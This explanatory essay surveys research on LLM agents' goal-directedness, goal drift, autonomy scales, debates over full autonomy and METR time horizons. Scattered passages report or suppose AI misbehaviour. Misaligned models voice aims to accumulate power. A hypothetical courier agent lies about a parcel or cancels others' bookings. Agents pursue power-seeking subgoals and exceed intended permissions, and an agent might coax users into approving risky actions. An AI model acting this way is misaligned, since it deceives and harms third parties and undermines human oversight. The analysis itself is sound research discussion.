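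The request doesn't specify whether a depot on the edge of London is good enough, or whether the sender would rather pay double than wait until Saturday. Scripted and search-based agents never have to settle such questions, because a designer has already defined success for them, well or badly, for example as the condition `(at parcel1 london)`. An LLM-based agent has a part in defining success. If it leaves the parcel at the depot and stops, it has in effect decided that the depot is good enough.

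The agent could ask the sender instead of guessing, but *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies in which language models, all now old, failed to ask clarifying questions. The agent's guess may also differ from a person's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models and people chose different goals when left to set their own.

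### Goals that people can read

People can read and change goals written in ordinary language. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that this makes LLM-based agents much easier to align with human intentions. Such an agent stores its goal as text and plans how to reach it, so people can predict its behaviour as they predict each other's, from what it seems to want and believe. The argument doesn't require the agent to have real desires, only to behave as though it did.

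Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think stating an LLM-based agent's goals in natural language helps with three problems. The first is reward misspecification, where developers train a system with a reward that doesn't capture what they want. The second is goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but makes it act wrongly in other situations. The third is that people can't interpret what a neural network has learned. For example, if developers trained a courier only by rewarding arrivals at one London depot, it might learn to head for that depot whatever the address. They can instead give an LLM-based courier the address in writing.

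The main objection is that the written goal may not be what drives behaviour. The model that reads the goal was also trained, so a bad reward can still have shaped it. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers asked deliberately misaligned models what they would do with total freedom. Some answered that they would create chaos or accumulate power, though no prompt had given them such a goal. However, a model may describe aims it would never act on.

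In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a milder case in actual behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

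Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could best reply that the written goal has to be the main influence on the agent's behavior, but not the only one. In the grid with a key and no door, the agent still reached the goal in 99% of runs. A written goal is also much easier to inspect than the numbers inside a network, even if it doesn't fully explain the agent's behavior.

Another critic, Yum, objects that if an agent is easy to steer, malicious people can easily steer it too. Kirk-Giannini replies that the original claim was about people losing control of AI, not misuse. This answers the objection to the paper, but Yum's point is still a reason for caution.

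### What philosophers require of an agent

Philosophers disagree about whether such systems are really agents. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, which even the scripted van has to some degree.

Butlin (2024) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that learn by reward meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that also search ahead with a model of the world can act for reasons. AlphaZero fits this account well, but LLM-based agents fit it less clearly because their models first learned to predict text rather than to obtain results. Developers now also train these models with reinforcement learning, which could bring them closer to Butlin's account.

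Course slides from Sorbonne Université describe another of Butlin's doubts, about how rich a role a state must play to count as a genuine desire. The sentence "deliver by Friday" affects what the courier agent does next, but it disappears when the job ends. A person's desires usually last longer and influence much more. Those who disagree reply that a short-lived desire may still be a desire.

Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) describes each system by how far it is goal-directed and autonomous, how directly it affects the world, how well it plans over the long term, and whether it acts for reasons. It doesn't draw a single line between agents and other systems. A chess program, for example, would score high on planning and low on affecting the world. Such a profile doesn't settle whether a borderline system is an agent, but it may be more informative than a yes-or-no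 answer.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, do propose a threshold. An agent's history, its repertoire of behaviour and its environment must all influence its actions and goals, which must influence them in turn. An LLM-based agent that keeps notes between sessions comes closer to this than a model on its own. One might object that an agent pursuing only a user's goal forms no goals itself, but it does form subgoals, as an employee does.

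Planning autonomy can be counted without resolving this dispute. Whether or not the courier agent has desires, the sender didn't choose Thursday's ferry.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

If an agent's words may mislead, researchers can try to infer its goal from what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The score for a single decision is

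average of ln p − ln(1/k),

where k is the number of options and p is the probability that the goal-based prediction gave to the option the mouse took. The prediction allows for any level of competence and uses the level that fits best.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average of ln p is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, and ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69. The score is the difference between them, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal.

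The method has trouble separating goals from subgoals. If the courier agent's job ends when it hands the parcel to a London driver at Dover, it can affect the delivery only through the handover. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, an agent appears to be directed at least as much towards the intermediate result as towards the final one. An observer couldn't tell whether the agent cared about the delivery or only about the handover.

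MacDermott and colleagues warn that applying their measure of goal-directedness to the text a language model writes would reveal little, because any system that behaves predictably looks perfectly directed towards its own actions. Vague requests also make the measure harder to apply because they provide no definite goal to test against. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a similar criticism of behavioural measures in general.

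An agent's goal can also be hard to infer from its behaviour when its picture of the world is wrong. Arghal and colleagues trained a separate program to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so the agent may often have been heading for the goal's location in its own picture. Some of these moves would be right by chance, however, since a grid often offers more than one good move. The researchers also couldn't reliably change the agent's behaviour by altering this activity, so they haven't shown that the reconstructed picture guided its moves.

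### Whether agents use the abilities they have

An agent may understand its goal and still not try very hard to reach it. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities and resources towards a given goal. They calculate it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose an agent would build a tower 15 cm high by choosing at random and 18 cm high by making full use of its measuring skill. If its actual tower is 17 cm high, its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm possible over random choice. An agent that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring skill allows.

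The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks with three to five blocks, with 30 runs for each setting. In one task, the agent had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a small error. The other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, building those towers despite random disturbances, and doing all of this without knowing the blocks' heights. To estimate how well a model would perform if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each ability separately and simulated the combined result.

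Most models fell short, taking fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall somewhat but didn't eliminate it. The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the test measured a fairly stable trait. In a check with Gemini models, longer contexts didn't fully explain the shortfall.

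A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model has no aim. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The test measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt. It also leaves out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses, so its scores are weak evidence about current agents.

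### Goal drift

Over a long run, an agent may stray from its goal even though no one has changed it, which researchers call goal drift. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In commitment drift, the intention disappears from later contexts, as when the courier agent no longer has a record of the Friday deadline. In binding drift, the agent still has the intention but loses track of what it refers to, and might send the wrong parcel.

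Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran the first detailed test of goal drift. An agent managed a simulated investment fund and had to either maximise profits or minimise carbon emissions. Each goal required buying different shares. The agent received emails and news articles that pushed it towards the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget spent on companies that suited the assigned goal. An agent that spent 80% of its money correctly without pressure and 60% under pressure scored 0.2.

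Given a plain statement of the profit goal, four models from 2024 had average scores between 0.51 and 0.93 over 20 runs. Adding sentences that told the agent to pursue only that goal greatly reduced drift. This supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view that people can steer such agents with words, though one plain sentence wasn't enough.

In another version, the agent first had to pursue profits temporarily as a step towards cutting emissions, then notice when that phase was complete and return to the main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right shares even after 64. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

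The drift seems to come more from the agent's own past behaviour than from the length of the context. Replacing the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token produced little drift. Filling the phase with nonsense replies attributed to the agent produced more drift as the number of replies grew. Arike and colleagues call this only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

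Newer models resist direct pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. In a second setting, a hospital queue, most models recovered. This weakness could matter when one agent takes over another's work, as often happens in multi-agent systems.

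Some apparent drift came from how the agent interpreted its goal. GPT-5 mini strayed from the goal when the prompt omitted that it covered shares the fund already held, and followed the goal when the prompt included this. Menon and colleagues suggest that the agent was either unsure what the goal covered or chose a reading that suited preferences it already had.

Recent agents can also keep to a detailed goal for hours. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents running GPT-6 Astra and three other current models build 3D games from scratch, with about 1,000 model calls per run. In the development logs, agents rarely lost track of the goal. But each agent had a specification of at least 2,500 words, and nobody tried to persuade it to build something else.

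### Agents without a task

Researchers have also given agents no task, leaving them to choose their own goals. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its last message in each cycle was carried into the next as a note to itself. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project, such as designing an algorithm based on ant colonies. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven, it philosophised about its own nature.

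GPT-5 and o3 chose projects and Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised every time. Since all the models had the same instructions, training probably explains most of the difference. The prompt wasn't neutral, though, because it described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration".

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents could move, jump, and carry or throw objects. They built towers, laid out patterns, tried bowling and invented rules for themselves. One agent placed eight blocks in a circle and set out to hop around them without touching the ground. When the researchers later gave the agents set tasks, they generally did better than newcomers.

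Unlike scripted and search-based agents, these agents chose their own goals. But their designers influenced the choice. A file described the agent as curious and easily bored, and the scaffold prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. Without those instructions, an agent might have had less reason to go bowling.

### Useful but unwanted subgoals

Even when the user chooses the goal, the agent may choose subgoals that the user would reject. Suppose Thursday's ferry is full. The courier agent could cancel another customer's booking, or describe the parcel as urgent medicine to get priority. Either would help the parcel arrive by Friday. The sender would probably object to both, but the request doesn't forbid them, perhaps because the sender never thought to rule them out.

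Search-based agents can have the same problem. If the domain file includes an action for removing other people's parcels from a full van, a planner will use it whenever it helps, unless the designer forbids or heavily penalizes it. But the designer wrote the list of actions and can check it for dangerous ones. An LLM-based agent with email and a shell has far too many options for anyone to review in advance.

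How agents form goals and subgoals is a central concern in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Some subgoals, such as acquiring money or access, help with almost any goal, so an agent might adopt them even when its given goal is harmless. An agent may also keep pursuing a temporary subgoal after it has served its purpose, as the weaker models in Arike and colleagues' study did with profit-seeking. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than was intended.

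Greater effort doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles require an agent to hold back, because the end doesn't justify every means. A courier agent would score highest on their measure if it used all its abilities to meet the Friday deadline, including any ability to persuade others to let it onto a full ferry.

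## How autonomy is defined and graded

Users have to decide how closely to watch an agent, and regulators may want stricter rules for agents that nobody watches. Researchers have therefore devised scales for grading autonomy. Most of these scales mainly measure freedom from supervision, so a program that does no planning can score near the top.

### Scales for older machines

Engineers were already grading factory automation in the 1950s, according to *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025). *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) mentions a later ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for remotely operated undersea machines. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) summarises a shorter scale from 2021 that shows the usual steps. At successive levels, the machine advises a person, acts once the person approves, acts unless the person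 objects, acts and then reports, and finally acts independently.

The best-known scale of autonomy today is for cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe its six levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 1 a single system assists. A Level 2 car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. A Level 3 car does all the driving in certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. Level 4 needs no driver in those conditions, and Level 5 needs none anywhere. The levels differ in who drives, who takes over and where the car can drive itself, but a person can still choose the destination at every level.

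Porter and colleagues object that a single autonomy level combines too many properties. Carmakers have resorted to labels like "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", and Level 3 requires a human fallback for cars but not for ships on one maritime scale. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues had already proposed grading information gathering, analysis, choice of action and execution separately. Under that scheme, a courier firm could fully automate its traffic reports and still leave the choice of road to a dispatcher.

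### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade an agent by the role its design gives the user:

- **Operator (L1).** The user plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- **Collaborator (L2).** The user and agent plan together and divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- **Consultant (L3).** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice and preferences.
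- **Approver (L4).** The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- **Observer (L5).** The user can read the agent's log and switch it off, but can't otherwise influence it.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" illustrates all five of its levels with one research assistant, keeping the assistant's model, tools and environment the same. This supports the paper's claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. The paper also proposes that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and review the certificate if the agent's tools or environment change.

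The proposed test fits this claim poorly. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as L5 if its success rate reaches a threshold. If it falls short, a standby user gives more help in each round until the agent reaches the threshold. The test therefore finds the least help the agent needs, which largely measures its capability. Easier tasks would raise the agent's level without a change to its design.

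### Grading the code

Cihon and colleagues grade an agent without running it. They inspect its orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that directs the model's inputs and outputs, and grade five attributes separately. Two of these, actions and environment, determine the agent's impact, and the other three concern oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
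| Actions | Conversation only | Prepared tools | Any code |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Isolated from the host computer | Access to the host computer and the internet |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Agent always consults the user | Agent consults the user about stopping | Agent never consults the user |
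| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Some grades follow directly from a setting. In AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, developers set human input to "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers graded ten AutoGen applications and found that eight could run arbitrary code and seven never consulted the user. Their agreement was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools.

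Inspecting an agent's code takes few resources and can't cause an accident, but it misses behaviour that appears only when the agent runs. Feng and colleagues object that it doesn't show how the agent and user interact. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty in judging whether an agent that asks for approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click. They also leave out goal-setting, which depends on the model and how people deploy it.

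### Profiles with four or eight dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four properties separately. Their autonomy scale, adapted from the one for cars, refers to the "principal", the person or people directing the system:

- **A.0:** The system acts only as the principal dictates.
- **A.1:** It can do one automated task.
- **A.2:** It can do a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take control.
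- **A.3:** It does most tasks independently but needs input for critical decisions.
- **A.4:** It does all tasks independently in certain circumstances.
- **A.5:** It does all tasks without oversight or control.

Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, reached through people, or physical. Goal complexity rises from pursuing a single goal directly (GC.1), through breaking a goal into subgoals (GC.3), to generating new goals (GC.5). Generality ranges from one speciality to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

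Agents with the same autonomy grade can differ in goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both receive A.3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo receives only GC.2 for goal complexity and G.1 for generality, compared with GC.4 and G.3 for Claude.

Grades from different schemes are also hard to compare. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats A.3 as equivalent to L2 when choosing which agents to include, although an A.3 system does most of the work independently and an L2 agent shares both the planning and the work with its user.

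Porter and colleagues use eight dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5 and plotted on a radar chart.

| INSYTE dimension | Level 0 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | People encoded all the rules | People mostly specified high-level objectives |
| Adaptiveness | Works only without uncertainty or change | Handles many foreseen and several unforeseen changes, and improves over time |
| Breadth | One type of task | Many types of task |
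| Depth | One routine step | Many very complex steps |
| Environmental diversity | Nothing else in the environment | Unlimited kinds of objects and interactions |
| Environmental dynamism | Little or no change | At least two of frequency, speed and size of change are high |
| Independence from intervention | Needs continuous human intervention | Needs none |
| Independence from oversight | Needs continuous monitoring | People check it only after an accident or incident |

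The last two dimensions are separate because a system that needs little help may still require monitoring, for example for legal reasons. Underspecification is closer to planning autonomy, because Porter and colleagues describe it as freedom from the engineer rather than the operator. But it measures how a system acquired its rules, whether or not the system plans, so a program that learned to label photographs from labelled examples would score 3.

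### Grading a coding agent and a script

Suppose a coding agent can run shell commands on its user's laptop, and the user asks it to fix a bug in an online shop. In one run, the agent must ask before every command, and the user approves them all. In another, it runs commands without asking and contacts the user only when it is stuck or finished.

A monitoring script on the shop's server, by comparison, requests the home page every minute and restarts the server after three failures in a row. It never consults anyone, and people read its log only after an outage.

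The criteria leave room for judgement, but reasonable grades would be:

| Scheme and property | Coding agent, with approvals | Coding agent, without approvals | Monitoring script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng: user's role | L1 | L4 | L5 |
| Cihon: human in the loop | Lower | Middle | Higher |
| Cihon: actions | Higher | Higher | Middle |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: goal complexity | GC.4 | GC.4 | GC.1 |
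| INSYTE: independence from intervention | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| INSYTE: independence from oversight | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| INSYTE: underspecification | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Planning decisions made by the agent** | **5 of 7** | **5 of 7** | **0 of 7** |

Every grade based on supervision rises when the user no longer has to approve commands, even if the agent runs the same ones. With or without approvals, the user sets the goal and the designer supplies the shell. The agent chooses the subgoals and the next command, predicts what each command will do, decides whether to revise its plan, and judges when the bug is fixed. If the user had refused a command, they would have shared the choice of the next action.

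The run with approvals fits Feng and colleagues' scale awkwardly. The amount of supervision best matches L1, where the user is an operator and is supposed to plan the work. But in this run the agent plans and the user only approves, so the planning looks more like L3 or L4.

The script rates as more autonomous than the coding agent on every measure of supervision, although the script's designer made all seven planning decisions. Feng and colleagues' scheme doesn't strictly cover the script, which contains no AI model, but they give a similar example of an agent that can use only a calculator yet has high autonomy if it runs in the background without supervision. When Anthropic scored the autonomy of real tool calls from 1 to 10, routine system checks also averaged higher (8.0) than deploying bug fixes (4.8).

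The script's A.4 grade is more debatable because the script does only one job, which could also justify A.1. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo's driverless car A.4 for its independence within driving, and the script is similarly independent within monitoring.

Zheng and colleagues' scheme, which grades capability and permission separately, would fit the script poorly for the opposite reason. The script would probably get the lowest capability level, which limits its permission to the level where a person starts every task. A harmless program that runs unattended would therefore exceed its permitted autonomy.

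### A scale based on what the model controls

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale that comes closer to measuring planning autonomy. It grades how much the language model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. As the levels rise, the model first chooses between prepared paths, then chooses a tool and its inputs, and then also decides which steps to take and when to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

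The coding agent reaches the top level in both runs because it writes and runs code in each. The monitoring script has no model, so the scale doesn't cover it. But a model can reach the top level without planning much. The sample program for that level has only two fixed steps, creating the code and executing it, so a workflow whose designer fixed every step could also reach the top level.

### Which planning decisions the schemes grade

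| Planning decision | Where the schemes grade it |
|---|---|
| Goal | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's highest level of goal complexity |
| Subgoals | Feng's roles (the user plans at L1, the agent from L3 up); Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity |
| Available actions | Cihon's grade for actions; Mitchell's highest level |
| Assumed effects of actions | None |
| Next action | Cihon's grade for orchestration; Mitchell's middle levels |
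| Whether to revise | INSYTE's adaptiveness |
| When to stop or ask | Feng's roles; Cihon's human in the loop; Mitchell's multi-step level |

Some of these matches are only partial. Goal complexity measures whether a system can handle subgoals, not whether it chose them. INSYTE's adaptiveness is more useful here because its levels distinguish responses a designer prepared from those the system works out during operation.

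None of the schemes directly grades whether the designer or the agent determines what each action is assumed to do. For example, AlphaZero was given the rules of its games and MuZero learned a model of them, but both would probably get the same autonomy grade under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criteria.

Researchers also disagree about whether asking for help makes an agent less autonomous. On Feng and colleagues' scale, more frequent consultation generally means a lower level. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses Mirsky's scale, on which an agent rises from L2 to L3 only if it can recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. If the courier agent learned to ask the sender about a doubled ferry price, it could move down Feng and colleagues' scale and up Mirsky's.

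### Does autonomy belong to the agent?

The schemes differ partly because their designers disagree about what has autonomy. One view is that autonomy is a property of the system. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines it as how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without human help. This makes autonomy a kind of capability, so restricting an agent's permissions wouldn't reduce it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes an older definition from Russell and Norvig's textbook, which says an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns. By that standard, the monitoring script has almost no autonomy.

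Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how much user involvement the design requires. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also defines it by where the designer puts human checkpoints, and separates it from what the agent can do. For example, requiring approval to delete a database doesn't make the deletion reversible. An organisation can check permissions fairly easily, but can learn little from them about who planned the work.

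A third view is that autonomy depends on the agent, the user and the task together. Anthropic's study of its own products supports this, since users chose how much to approve in advance and Claude sometimes stopped to ask for clarification. The request also matters, because with the same model and permissions, "fix the bug" leaves the coding agent five planning decisions, while "change the tax rate on line 40 to 20%, then stop" leaves it almost none.

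Planning autonomy fits this third view best, because who makes a decision can change from one task to the next. But a product then can't have one fixed grade, which is inconvenient for anyone certifying it.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They reviewed research, product marketing, surveys and news reports, and considered how giving up more control to agents affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They expect greater autonomy to make agents more helpful in some ways but also riskier. They argue about likely effects and didn't measure how often harm occurs.

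Mitchell and colleagues' most specific argument is about security. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes new code may open a breach that no developer foresaw. Errors can also build up over many steps, and people may trust a system that is usually right even when it is wrong. They therefore prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

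They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for human checks, but we can learn little from it about the particular danger of agents that write their own code, since the mistake came from a warning system designed to report missiles, not to plan.

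Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define a fully autonomous system differently, as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A coding agent that fixes the bug it was given would not qualify, however much code it wrote.

Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two possible exceptions. One is when the material is too complex for the user to understand, so the user's intervention may make the result worse. The other is when the agent works in a closed environment and may be unable to affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited and it is reliably aligned. Cloos and colleagues let agents choose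 their own goals on a simulated island, where they could do no harm beyond throwing blocks.

Some other defenders of full autonomy think artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, would be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. Adewumi and colleagues discuss the related argument that human involvement slows progress, and answer that removing people would deprive them of a meaningful role.

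Hooker and Kim reply that a truly autonomous agent must be ethical, using "autonomous" in Kant's sense of acting on universal moral principles. Adewumi and colleagues object that people are supposedly autonomous and often behave badly. A simpler objection is that an agent can write its own code or work unsupervised without being autonomous in Kant's sense.

Others argue that full autonomy is impossible because abandoning its final goal would work against that goal, so an AI could not rationally do it. Adewumi and colleagues dispute this, citing tests in which models departed from the goals they had been given. Even if the impossibility argument were sound, it would not refute Mitchell and colleagues, because an agent with a fixed goal can still write harmful code to achieve it.

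The case for human control is strongest where an agent's actions could do serious damage, but that control depends on people paying attention. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions.

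## How long a task agents can complete without help

People often judge an agent's autonomy by the length of the tasks it can finish alone, which none of the scales above measures directly. Task length mostly reflects capability, because an agent can make the same kinds of planning decisions in ten minutes of work as in a week. But over a week, it has many more chances to make a bad decision.

### How errors add up

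Small gains in the reliability of each step make much longer tasks possible. If a task has 100 steps and fails when any of them goes wrong, an agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each step right has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of completing it. At 99.9% per step, the agent's chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%, and it would have about a 37% chance of completing a task with 1,000 steps.

Repairing mistakes can have the same effect as avoiding them. If an agent makes an error in a share e of its steps, then notices and repairs a share r of those errors, it completes n steps with probability

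(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

With e = 1%, an agent completes 100 steps about 90% of the time if it repairs nine errors in ten, and 61% of the time if it repairs only half. The formula optimistically assumes that repairs always work and never cause new errors. The courier agent can correct a wrong date if it rereads the booking in time, but it can't get the parcel to London by Friday once the parcel has left for Lisbon.

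Agents manage longer tasks in programming than in most other work. One reason may be that an agent can run its code and see many errors within seconds, which makes mistakes unusually easy to correct.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of task length is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

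1. **Time people on each task.** METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. **Run the agent.** The agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
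3. **Fit a curve.** A logistic curve relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit determines h, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t = h, the exponent is zero and P is one half.

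A hypothetical agent with h = 4 hours and β = 0.7 has an 80% horizon of about one hour. Setting P = 0.8 gives β(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives log₂ h − log₂ t ≈ 1.98, which means halving four hours almost twice. On the same curve, the agent's 90% horizon is 27 minutes and its 99% horizon is two and a half minutes.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. One of the original paper's main authors, responding to criticisms on METR's behalf, estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

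Random slips explain only some of the failures, because some tasks are evidently much harder for an agent than others of the same length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent passed all six runs on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed all six on another third. If each run had been an independent coin toss, the agent would have passed all six on only one task in 64.

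### The trend and the latest estimates

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. It extrapolated that within five years agents would independently complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, re-estimated 14 models on 228 tasks instead of the original 170. Some of the results were:

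| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |

On the new tasks, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old ones. Some of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

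By May 2026, METR's test had too few long tasks to measure the best agents reliably. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By METR's estimate, only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had human timings for just five of those.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, added much longer tasks. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). This task length, or horizon, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow from a 40-hour week to a month of work (167 hours) in about another seven months.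 The original paper had projected a one-month horizon in 2030.

The update also tested judgement, where the models did worse. In one task they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Agents can't check their answers to these tasks the way they can check code by running it.

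### What a time horizon leaves out

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that took the people METR timed eight hours, not to how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task, because the problems don't depend on one another. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

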